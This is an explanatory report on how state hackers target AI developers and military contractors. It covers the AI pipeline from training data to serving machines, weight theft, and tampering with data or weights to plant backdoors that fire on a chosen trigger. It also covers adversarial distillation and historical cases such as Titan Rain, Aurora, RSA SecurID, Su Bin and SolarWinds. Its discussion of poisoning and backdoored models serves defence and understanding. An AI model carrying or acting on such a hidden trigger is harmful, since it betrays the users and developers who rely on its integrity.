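# State Hacking of AI Developers and Military AI Contractors

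## What state hackers want from an AI developer's systems

State hackers are people who break into computers for a government, as its employees, soldiers or contractors. Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and contractors that build AI for armed forces hold material that a foreign government could want. US intelligence chiefs have named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the leading cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) lists 44 campaigns against American targets between 2012 and 2024 that the US government has attributed to states. The purposes of these campaigns include spying on government agencies, stealing intellectual property and destroying computer equipment.

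An AI developer's pipeline is the chain of data, code, machines and people that produces a released model. Each part gives an intruder something different to steal or damage.

### From raw data to a user's screen

A developer building a chatbot starts with training data, the text and other material from which the model learns. For a large model, this runs to terabytes. Much of it comes from the public web or commercial aggregators, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organisation, so an attacker often gains little by copying it and more by changing it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, warns that anyone who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the model's decision logic, because the model learns that logic from the data.

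The engineers write only part of the software they use for training. The rest comes from packages, which are shared software that other programs build on. An attacker who tampers with a popular package can reach everyone who installs it. In 2024 somebody compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with agencies from seven other countries, describes the case without attributing it to anyone.

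The developer keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds every version of every file and records who changed it. A spy only has to read the code to gain the research know-how in it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of improvements could match a model with an eighth of the computing power. The same know-how is also spread across documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, which makes it harder to protect than a single file.

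The build system comes next. Its automated machines fetch the code and packages and assemble them into the program that runs. Engineers review each other's source code but seldom inspect the build's output, so they can miss a change that hackers slip in at this stage.

The program runs on a training cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips working together. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so an intruder who only halted a run would still cause an expensive loss. An intruder on the cluster could also read the model during training or interfere with what it learns.

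The cluster produces the model's weights, the numbers, possibly trillions of them, that are learned in training and make up the model. A competitor needs the data, algorithms and chips to reproduce a model without stealing it, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (how the weights are arranged) and enough chips to run it. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. It put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

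To answer users, the developer copies the weights to serving machines, which receive questions and send replies over the internet. The developer cannot simply disconnect these machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported that in 2024 OpenAI described models as vulnerable because they have to be accessible online to be useful, and said malicious actors were already targeting them. The serving machines also handle whatever users type, which may interest a spy more than the model does.

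Staff get into all of these systems with credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof of identity. A credential is as valuable to a hacker as the systems it opens. If an engineer's token opens both the repository and the cluster, a hacker who steals it can get into both, and the login records will show the engineer's name.

### Copying, altering and stopping

A foreign service that copied a chatbot's weights through espionage could run the model on its own chips, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. It could also study the weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article drawing on an interview with two of the RAND authors, gives the example of a thief who studies a stolen fraud-detection model to learn how it catches fraud and so how to evade it.

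Manipulation means altering a system. An intruder who changes the weights of a model that helps run a factory could disrupt production without stealing anything.

Disruption means stopping the developer's work. An intruder might wipe the storage that holds a half-finished training run, forcing the developer to start again unless it has backups. But ransomware gangs deliberately attacked their victims' backups in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly summary of break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

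Security specialists describe these aims as attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. They call for different defences, but an intruder need not choose between them in advance. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists extracting data, altering a system's behaviour, denying access to it, destroying it and enabling other operations among intruders' objectives (ODNI 2017). A developer that catches someone copying files therefore still has to check whether that person changed any.

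Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact and the model working as before, so evidence of the theft has to come from records of who opened the file and from outgoing network traffic. RAND lists the large size of the weights among the reasons their theft is easier to monitor or prevent. Sending one terabyte over a connection that carries a billion bits per second takes more than two hours. A stolen research idea is harder to spot in outgoing traffic because it may fit in one message.

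Changes to a model's weights can go unnoticed because an engineer who opens the file sees only numbers and cannot tell a wrong one from a right one. Testing the model catches general damage, but not necessarily a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. According to NCSC-NZ, the size and complexity of training datasets make tampering hard to detect, particularly when it happens at the source, before the developer collects the data.

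Defenders therefore use software to compare files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files' contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and changing one digit of one weight changes the hash completely. A developer can record the hash when training ends and compute it again before loading the model. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed.

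An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature guards against this. The person who approves a file combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file was signed with that secret key and hasn't changed since. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise signing the original training data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. Neither a hash nor a signature can show whether the file was sound to begin with. If someone tampered with the file before it was signed, the signature will still be valid. An intruder who has stolen the secret key can also sign a tampered file.

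That limit matters most in a supply-chain attack, where the intruder reaches a target by first compromising software or a supplier that the target trusts. The attack can happen while a supplier is developing, shipping or updating a product. The victim may check the supplier's signature, find it valid and still install the intruder's code. An AI developer depends on many software packages, data vendors and cloud services, and has to trust each of them to some extent.

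### How an intrusion unfolds

Most descriptions of an intrusion derive from the "kill chain" in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin that the arms maker Lockheed Martin published in 2010. The paper takes the term from US military targeting doctrine and divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruders research a target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, get it to run, install an implant (a program that lets them return), connect the implant to a server they control, and then pursue their goal, which is usually to collect data, encrypt it and send it out. Often the first machine holds nothing of interest, and the intruders use it to reach others.

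Intruders' methods have changed since Lockheed Martin's analysts watched for email attachments, websites and USB sticks. In Mandiant's investigations of 2025, intruders most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, in 32 per cent of cases. They persuaded someone over the telephone in 11 per cent and used deceptive email in 6 per cent. Some stole keys and tokens from software suppliers and used them to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers. Prompt patching is at best a partial defence, because Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, a week before a patch exists.

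In the 2025 cases, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions overall. An implant called BRICKSTORM remained on network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher points out that by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer establish how the intruder got in or how much was taken. The detection times cover only intrusions that someone eventually discovered.

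Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their chain that intruders have to get through every stage, while the defender has to block only one. Intruders also reuse tools and servers because building everything afresh is expensive, and each reuse gives the defender something to recognise. The paper's example follows one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruders return with a new delivery method that gets past the earlier defences, but they use the same exploit and fail again.

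The argument holds best against intruders who reuse the same servers and malware. Kutscher warns that attackers now change servers so quickly, and use so much custom malware, that lists of known bad addresses and files are no longer enough. He recommends watching for unusual behaviour instead. Stolen credentials weaken the argument further, because someone who logs in with a valid token may need no malicious file, exploit or implant, which leaves the defender fewer stages at which to intervene.

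### Routes that need no break-in

Of the ways to get at a model without hacking into the developer's computers, distillation is the one people most often confuse with theft of the weights. It means training one model on another model's answers. It is a normal and economical technique when the owner agrees, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial use. In adversarial distillation, a competitor opens accounts, asks very large numbers of questions and trains on the replies, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other China-based companies of doing this on an industrial scale, across millions of exchanges. The companies allegedly used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and bought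 subscriptions in bulk.

State services can type inputs that make a model misbehave without changing its files, bribe an employee to abuse access the developer granted, or break into the building to reach the machines. The human routes may be better for stealing know-how, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated them highly feasible for adversaries at every skill level.

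### Who did it

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators start with the malware and signs of working habits that the intruders left on the victim's machines. They trace the servers that controlled the malware and ask who would have wanted to target this particular victim. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* adds traces of identity to the evidence worth weighing. Investigators also rely heavily on reuse, because the same custom-made implant reporting to the same server links two break-ins. Governments can add intelligence such as intercepted communications, which private investigators usually lack.

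Any of these clues can mislead. Different groups may use the same tool, and capable intruders set up new servers, disguise their activity as legitimate and delete the records of it. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) distinguishes how an intrusion worked, what sort of operation and attacker was behind it, and who was responsible and why. Forensic traces can often establish how it worked, but naming the responsible party and its motive takes more assumption and judgement, so Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Security firms often stop short of naming a government. Mandiant, for example, uses labels such as UNC6201 to group activity it tracks together without identifying who is responsible.

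US investigators express their certainty in fixed terms. High confidence means they have no reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. Certainty can vary even within one accusation. In the distillation advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name the six companies without qualification but say only that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

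The strength of an attribution also depends on who makes it. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's verdict highest, followed by an indictment, an official statement, research by security firms, and anonymous officials in the press. Victims' claims rank last, as conjecture, because they rarely come with evidence. An AI developer's claim about who attacked it therefore starts in the lowest category, but if the developer publishes its technical findings, the claim deserves as much weight as a security firm's research.

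Many intrusions are never attributed. Investigators are scarce, and Rid and Buchanan observe that a company that sees no obvious damage may decide not to look for the culprit. Copying data does no obvious damage, so the public record probably undercounts espionage more than any other aim.

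## 2003 to 2018: Weapons designs stolen from defence contractors

In the early 2000s the US armed forces protected their secrets mainly by keeping them on classified networks with no connection to the internet, and contractors had to do the same with classified work. Ordinary office networks held everything else, including much everyday engineering work. In 2005 Pentagon officials acknowledged that hackers probed the department's websites hundreds of times a day, but said they knew of no breach of a classified site. By then hackers had been copying military data from unclassified networks for about two years.

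### Titan Rain and the Joint Strike Fighter

Federal investigators gave the code name Titan Rain to a group of hackers who broke into Lockheed Martin in September 2003 and, several months later, into Sandia National Laboratories, which designs US nuclear weapons. Much of what the public knows about them comes from Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies*, a 2005 article about Shawn Carpenter, a Sandia security analyst who tracked the group from home at night.

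The intruders gathered as many files as they could in a hidden part of a hard drive, compressed them and sent them to relay machines in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan. Then they wiped their traces and left an implant. Each visit took 10 to 30 minutes. On one relay machine, Carpenter found hundreds of detailed schematics for a NASA Mars probe. He also copied files that the group had taken from Redstone Arsenal, an army base, including specifications for the system that plans army helicopter missions.

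None of the files known to be missing in 2005 contained classified information. Many were covered by export-control law, so an American company would have needed a government licence to send them abroad. Such files could still be kept on computers that were reachable from the internet.

Carpenter traced the hackers to three routers in the Chinese province of Guangdong and planted code in one of them that emailed him whenever they used it. He received almost 23,000 messages in two weeks. He and other analysts concluded that the Chinese government was responsible, but officials at three US agencies told Time that they did not yet know whether the intrusions came from a government, a private business or several unrelated hackers. China called the charge groundless. Outsiders often hijacked China's poorly defended servers, so tracing the intrusions to Guangdong did not prove that they began there.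 Titan Rain is best labelled as suspected state hacking, without a formal public attribution. Carpenter had broken into foreign computers himself, which US law forbids, and Sandia fired him.

The losses reported in April 2009 were much larger. According to AFP's *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009), which relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation, intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the Joint Strike Fighter, or F-35, a $300 billion programme. ABC News' *Fighter Jet Hack Far From First Government Breach* (2009) reported that they had probably got in through a contractor's network. The jet's main contractors were Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

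The thefts began in 2007 and continued into 2008, according to Tenable's *AfterBites*, which put the total at tens of terabytes. The intruders encrypted the files as they took them, and nobody could say exactly what was stolen. Unnamed former officials thought the intrusion came from China, but the government made no public attribution. The Pentagon's inspector general had raised an earlier alarm in a report about BAE, but withdrew it in October 2008 because it lacked enough evidence that advanced technology might have leaked, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*.

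The F-35 programme reportedly kept its most sensitive data on machines without an internet connection, which seems to have protected that data. Officials said that the thieves got nothing classified. But the ordinary networks had held terabytes of material on the aircraft's design and electronics, and AFP reported that the theft might make the F-35 easier to defend against.

### Operation Aurora

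Software companies had no classified networks to fall back on. In January 2010, Google disclosed in *A new approach to China* that it had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" in mid-December and had lost intellectual property. Google said the same intruders had targeted at least twenty other large companies. *The Dragon and the Computer* (Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef, 2013) counted thirty-two targets besides Google and Adobe, including Symantec, Yahoo and Northrop Grumman. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

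Accounts of its purpose differ. Google said a primary goal was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, but the intruders had reached only two accounts and seen no message contents. Harvard's *Aurora* summarises the security firm McAfee's conclusion that the main goal across the victims was source code. The intruders may well have wanted both, since few of the other companies ran an email service that dissidents used.

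In the Google case, an employee apparently followed a link in a chat message to a website that exploited an unknown flaw in Internet Explorer and installed an implant. The intruders reached the companies' code repositories from a handful of machines like this one. Shakarian and colleagues explain that administrators had focused on keeping strangers out of the network and had paid less attention to the repositories inside it. An intruder who got past the outer defences therefore found years of work in one place. AI developers keep their training code in the same kind of repository.

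The New York Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that the thieves had probably taken the code for Gaia, the system that let users sign in to all of Google's services with one password. A rival could use the code to build a similar system, or a spy could search it for flaws that would let them into accounts. Google responded by adding a layer of encryption.

Companies struggled to establish what they had lost because skilled intruders hide the evidence of their activity. The article "Where's the body?" by the security researcher George Kurtz discusses this problem.

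The evidence of Chinese state involvement is stronger for Aurora than for Titan Rain, but still circumstantial. VeriSign analysts cited by Shakarian and colleagues traced the attack to a single source, which they believed was either the Chinese government's own agents or others acting on its behalf. Other investigators pointed to two Chinese schools. A professor at one said outsiders frequently hijacked its IP addresses, and a dean at the other said his students lacked the skill to carry out the attack.

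### How the theft from RSA opened a door at Lockheed Martin

RSA was an American security company whose SecurID tokens protected remote access at defence contractors, banks and government offices. About 40 million tokens were in use in 2011. A token is a small device that displays a new six-digit code roughly every minute, and the owner types the code and a PIN to log in.

The token computes each code from the current minute and a secret number called the seed. Every token has a different seed, which the factory stores inside it. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed and its own clock, so it can compute the same code and compare it with what the user typed. A guess has a one in a million chance of being right, but someone who has the seed can compute every code the token will ever show, without touching the token.

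On 17 March 2011 RSA announced that intruders had taken "certain information" about SecurID. They had got in with a deceptive email that exploited a flaw in Adobe software. RSA did not list what they took, but it was most likely the seeds. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* reported that the thieves appeared to have reached the database that held them. Outsiders had also reproduced the SecurID formula years before, so a copy of the formula alone would have been of little use.

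A thief with the seeds still had to work out which token belonged to which employee, but could do so by watching the employee log in. At any moment, about 40 of the 40 million tokens would show the same code, so one observed code would narrow the search to about 40 seeds, and a second would almost certainly leave one. In eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens* (2011), Harry Sverdlove of the security firm Bit9 suggested that the intruders had recorded an employee's keystrokes for this purpose. The recording would also have given them the user name and PIN.

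RSA said at first that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on its customers. This did not rule out an attack that combined the information with other methods, and Lockheed Martin suffered one on 21 May. RSA confirmed the connection on 2 June. Four days later it offered replacement tokens to customers "typically focused on protecting intellectual property", in a letter that Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) prints in full. In the letter, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that the thieves had most likely wanted defence secrets from the start. The affair cost RSA's parent company $66 million.

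The three contractors in the news that spring disclosed much less. Lockheed Martin (2011) described a "significant and tenacious attack" that its staff detected "almost immediately", and said that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. It did not mention RSA or say how far the intruders had got. According to IEEE Spectrum, Lockheed reset all its employees' passwords. It had already begun requiring an extra password after the theft from RSA, so the intruders had apparently got around that too.

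L-3 Communications, which made surveillance and communications equipment, never announced that it had been attacked. In a leaked memo of 6 April, an executive wrote that attackers had "actively targeted" the company using the compromised SecurID information, so the attempt came more than six weeks before the one on Lockheed. It is unclear from the memo whether they got in. A spokesperson said only that the company had resolved the incident.

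The evidence about Northrop Grumman is even weaker. The company shut down remote access without warning on 26 May and reset passwords across the organisation. IEEE Spectrum's *L-3 Communications Cyber Attacked Like Lockheed Martin* (2011) reported that Northrop would neither confirm nor deny an attack. Computerworld reported that Northrop had replaced all its SecurID tokens with another vendor's immediately after the RSA breach. If so, attackers could not have used stolen seeds against it. eWeek's headline says both L-3 and Northrop were hacked with cloned tokens, but its article does not establish that.

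A year later, General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that China was behind the theft from RSA, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). In his written testimony, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), he said at least one contractor had fallen victim to "actors wielding counterfeit credentials", but did not identify them. The theft from RSA is therefore officially attributed to China, but the intrusion at Lockheed is linked to China only through the stolen data. Cyber Command replaced every RSA token in the Defense Department, and Alexander reported no related intrusions there.

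In March 2011, the same month as the RSA theft, intruders took 24,000 files from a defence contractor in a single intrusion. The deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, disclosed the theft that July. Lefkow (2011), in *24,000 files stolen from defense contractor*, reported that Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, refused to name the country or the contractor, and did not believe that SecurID tokens had played any part. The files concerned systems still in development. Lynn said the theft had not set that work back, which is unsurprising because the contractor still had the originals.

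### Su Bin's shopping list

The accounts of the cases so far come from officials, companies and journalists. The prosecution of Su Bin produced court records and a guilty plea, which give a rare view of how the thieves chose what to take.

Su, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, admitted conspiring with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to break into American companies' computers, including Boeing's, and export military data. US officials identified the two as Chinese air force officers. The officers did the hacking, and Su used his knowledge of aircraft to tell them which companies and people to target.

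One of the officers would break into a network and email Su a list of its files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes a 1,467-page list on which Su highlighted 146 files and folders for the officer to steal, so that the officer didn't have to download and read irrelevant material. Su translated some of the stolen material from English into Chinese, showed C-17 files to experts in China and helped write reports on the value of what had been stolen. Some of these reports were addressed to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*.

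The main target was the C-17, Boeing's military transport aircraft. The Register (2014) reported that an FBI agent found a file listing in the conspirators' emails from January 2010 that closely matched the folders on Boeing's systems. How much they took is less certain. In the court filing, one of the officers claims 85,000 C-17 files. The Register (2016) reports a claim of 630,000 C-17 files (65 gigabytes), 220 megabytes on the F-22 fighter, and 32 American projects in total. Both C-17 figures come from hackers reporting their own success, so neither is a measured loss.

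For sentencing, the prosecutors had to put a dollar value on the theft. An air force colonel estimated that writing just seven of the C-17's technical manuals would cost about $1.9 million, or $1.5 million on the most cautious assumptions. Su's expert, who had not seen the manuals, estimated $742,000. Both figures measure the labour of producing the documents, which has little to do with what a foreign air force might gain from reading them. Su wrote that the data would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders", and he also hoped to sell it.

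Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison and Su's lawyers for 30. In July 2016 the judge gave him 46 months and a $10,000 fine. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's verdict as the strongest kind of evidence, which makes this the best-supported attribution of the period.

### The kill chain in practice

Lockheed's analysts had been studying intruders like these for years when Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin published their kill-chain paper. The paper divides an intrusion into stages and includes a planning table. Each row is a stage, and the columns list ways to respond: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. For instance, a mail filter can stop a malicious attachment at delivery, and a monitor on outgoing traffic can detect an implant when it contacts its server. If a row is empty, the defender has no way to resist an intruder at that stage.

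Hutchins and colleagues also advise analysts to keep studying an attack after they have blocked it. If analysts open a malicious email's attachment in a laboratory instead of just deleting the email, they learn which flaw the attachment exploits, what implant it installs and which server the implant contacts, and they can watch for all of these next time.

Their main example comes from March 2009. An email carried a PDF file that exploited an unpatched flaw in Adobe's reader. The next day a second email came with a different subject but the same exploit and implant. Nearly three weeks later a third carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. No patch could have stopped it and no list of known exploits could have detected it, but Lockheed's analysts recognised it because it shared technical details with the first two.

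The intruder who used the RSA data in 2011 skipped several of these stages by logging in with valid credentials. Lockheed's Steve Adegbite told the news site Dark Reading in 2013 that the credentials, including the SecurID code, belonged to a business partner, and that the account set off alarms by doing things its owner did not normally do. He credited the kill-chain method with preventing any loss. This is a company's account of its own success, but it fits the paper's main point, because the defenders could still notice the intruder at later stages after the login defences failed.

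### Contract rules and the Navy theft of 2018

Few contractors had analysts like Lockheed's, and a subcontractor with fifty employees might hold drawings for the same aircraft. The Pentagon responded by writing security requirements into its contracts. In 2013 it introduced clause 252.204-7012 of its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause covered sensitive but unclassified technical data, the kind hackers had stolen in Titan Rain and the F-35 breaches.

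In 2015 the Pentagon rewrote the clause around a new standard, SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard's 2016 revision contains 110 requirements. Among other things, contractors must limit who can open sensitive files, require more than a password at login, log activity and encrypt data in transit. The clause also requires them to report an intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days and pass on the same duties to subcontractors who handle the data.

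The deadline for meeting the standard was 31 December 2017. In January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor working for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. Nakashima and Sonne revealed the theft in the Washington Post that June, reporting that the stolen data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, sensor data and the submarine force's electronic warfare library. Unnamed US officials attributed the theft to China's Ministry of State Security.

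The contractor had kept all this material on an unclassified network, though officials told the Post that, taken together, it could count as classified. Classifying documents one at a time can miss this risk, because a large set of files can reveal far more than any single file in it. The officials did not name the contractor, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had met the new requirements.

Contractors largely vouched for their own compliance with the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently use even basic controls such as strong passwords and a second login factor. The Pentagon later began to require certification. Contractors must also report a breach within 72 hours, but that period starts only when they notice the intruder.

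### Whether the thieves caught up

American officials assumed that stolen designs save time. David Szady, who ran counterintelligence at the FBI, told Time in 2005 that China had no reason to spend longer developing a technology that it could steal and have ready in five years. Su and his partners promised their customers the same thing, though they had an incentive to exaggerate because they hoped to sell the stolen material. One of their reports said that material on a weapons project, which prosecutors call only Project A, had "extremely vital significance" for speeding up China's own version.

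Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the most developed case against this assumption in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, published in *International Security* in 2019. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex that countries behind in technology gain less than they once did from copying what the leader paid to invent, which many scholars had considered an advantage of being behind. By their figures, the F-4 fighter of the late 1950s ran on about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 runs on 1.7 million.

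Complexity matters because any two parts of a machine might interfere with each other. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 such pairs, and one with 1,000 parts has nearly half a million. Engineers discover most of these problems by building, testing and failing, and what they learn stays largely in the habits of experienced teams and their suppliers. A blueprint shows the solution that worked, but seldom the alternatives that failed or how a worker keeps a turbine blade within tolerance. A thief who lacks the industry to build such parts may be unable to use the blueprint.

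Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's response to the British battleship Dreadnought with China's development of the J-20 stealth fighter. Germany built comparable ships within a few years of Dreadnought's launch in 1906, because its shipyards and steelmakers could already do most of the work. The J-20, whose early versions relied on Russian engines, entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged that it still fell short of the F-22. They take the J-20 as evidence that even a rich country with extensive espionage could not quickly reproduce the performance of the best American weapons.

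The C-17 case fits their argument reasonably well. China's comparable transport, the Y-20, first flew in January 2013, three years after the hackers got into Boeing. But its development had begun before the theft, and the first Y-20s flew on Russian engines. The stolen files could have helped the designers with particular problems, but they cannot have given China the idea for the aircraft or the ability to build it.

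Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal later in 2019, and Gilli and Gilli answered them. The debate is hard to settle partly because it depends on what counts as catching up. China needs an aircraft good enough for its own plans, perhaps in larger numbers, and one inferior to the F-22 may suffice. Stealth fighters are also among the hardest things a country can copy, so the result may not apply to simpler weapons or to software, where the copied file is itself the product. Whether a model's weights are more like a blueprint or a finished machine is part of a later dispute.

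Events since 2019 have weakened Gilli and Gilli's conclusion more than their reasoning. By 2021 China was flying J-20s with Chinese-made engines, and in December 2024 two new tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chinese cities. The gap they described was real, but it did not last indefinitely. Nobody outside China can say how much of the progress came from theft and how much from decades of spending.

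The Su Bin records also suggest that files can carry know-how. Su translated the F-35 flight test plan, which had taken Lockheed and its partners nearly 60,000 hours of skilled work. It set out how many aircraft to build for testing, which components to test and how, and how to process the results. A Lockheed witness said that these choices reflected the judgement and expertise of its engineers. On the 1,467-page listing, Su had highlighted nineteen files with "testing" in their names. He seems to have understood that a test plan can spare a reader some of the trial and error that a blueprint does not record.

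A state could use much of the stolen material without copying the weapons. Shakarian and colleagues note that technical intelligence on a weapon can help an adversary find the weapon's vulnerabilities. A navy that learns what an American submarine's sensors can detect can change how its own ships operate.

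## 2017 to 2024: Tampering with software before it is released

The hackers who stole the F-35 and C-17 files copied them without changing the originals. By 2017 some state hackers were altering software companies' products so that the companies delivered the hackers' code to their own customers. In June 2017 hackers used an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program common in Ukraine, to spread a destructive program called NotPetya, which reached companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. That summer other hackers altered CCleaner, a free program for tidying up Windows computers. About 2.3 million machines received the altered version, but the hackers sent a second malicious program to only about 40 of them, at technology companies. Security researchers suspected a Chinese group.

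### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had explained the underlying problem decades earlier in his lecture accepting the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, printed in 1984, discussed the compiler, which translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source code looked normal, but the alteration was still visible in the compiler's source code. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers use the existing version to translate the next one. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler put both alterations into the new copy whenever it translated its own source code. He could then delete both from the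 source code, and every new version of the compiler would still contain them.

Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral of Thompson's lecture, that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code. Thompson added that he could have picked any program that handles other programs for his demonstration, and a company's build system is made up of such programs.

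### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets IT staff monitor and manage the machines on a network. Hackers got into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In a rehearsal that October, they added harmless code to Orion during the build to see whether it would reach the version customers received, and it did.

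In February 2020 the hackers used a tool that investigators call Sunspot on a server that built Orion. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds had hired, the tool checked every second whether the server had started building Orion. When a build began, Sunspot replaced one source file with a version containing an implant called Sunburst, and it restored the original when the build ended. It made the swap only if the original was exactly the version the hackers expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led developers to investigate.

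The code in the repository was unaltered, so reviewers could not find the tampering there. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds then signed the finished update and sent it to customers. Their computers accepted the update because it had a valid signature for the exact file the company had approved.

Customers could download altered updates from late March to early June 2020. Sunburst lay dormant for about two weeks after installation, then gathered information about the machine and contacted a server controlled by the hackers, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update. The White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) puts the number of exposed computer systems at more than 16,000. SolarWinds estimated that the hackers exploited fewer than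 100 customers. A US official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

Kevin Mandia, the chief executive of the security firm FireEye, described the next stage at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021). The hackers first went after keys and tokens so they could log in the way employees did. Then they read selected people's email and documents, and took source code from some victims. They used different servers for each victim, so a defender who identified one server could not use it to find the other victims.

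FireEye was itself a victim, and it discovered the operation by investigating a minor alert. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, recounts that in late November 2020 the company's staff were alerted that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. People often do this when a popular new phone comes out, but someone checked and found that the employee had not registered one.

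About 100 people then worked to find out how the intruders had got in. After they had exhausted their other leads, their only remaining clue was that the earliest trace of the intruders was on a SolarWinds server. They took the Orion update apart, working back from 3,500 executable files to more than a million lines of low-level code, and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the next day published ways to detect Sunburst. It also found a feature in the code that could stop Sunburst from running, and used it with help from Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy. This did not remove the hackers from networks where they had already found other ways in.

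Thousands of organisations had installed the update, and for more than eight months no one reported anything wrong with it. FireEye noticed the hackers only when they used a stolen login, several stages of the attack after the implant had arrived. Even then, detection depended on a firm with unusual skills choosing to follow up a routine alert.

On 5 January 2021 the US government called the operation "likely of Russian origin". In April it named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, with high confidence, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021). The UK government's *Russia*, a press release issued the same day, judged it "highly likely" that the SVR was responsible and the overall impact on Britain low. Russia denied involvement. CrowdStrike, which had examined the build server, did not attribute the tools to anyone.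 Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told the senators that the firm could not corroborate the Russian link but had seen nothing to contradict it. The governments did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check their conclusion.

At the hearing, witnesses and senators also disagreed about how to describe the operation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it reckless, because everyone depends on software updates and the hackers had put thousands of bystanders at risk to reach a few targets. He compared them to a burglar who turns off the alarms in a whole city to break into one apartment. Senator Marco Rubio cautioned against calling it an attack before the facts supported the word, because everything known at the time pointed to an intelligence operation. GAO also says the main purpose was espionage, but adds that the hackers could have used the same access to cause far more destruction,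 which NotPetya had already shown was possible.

### The xz backdoor

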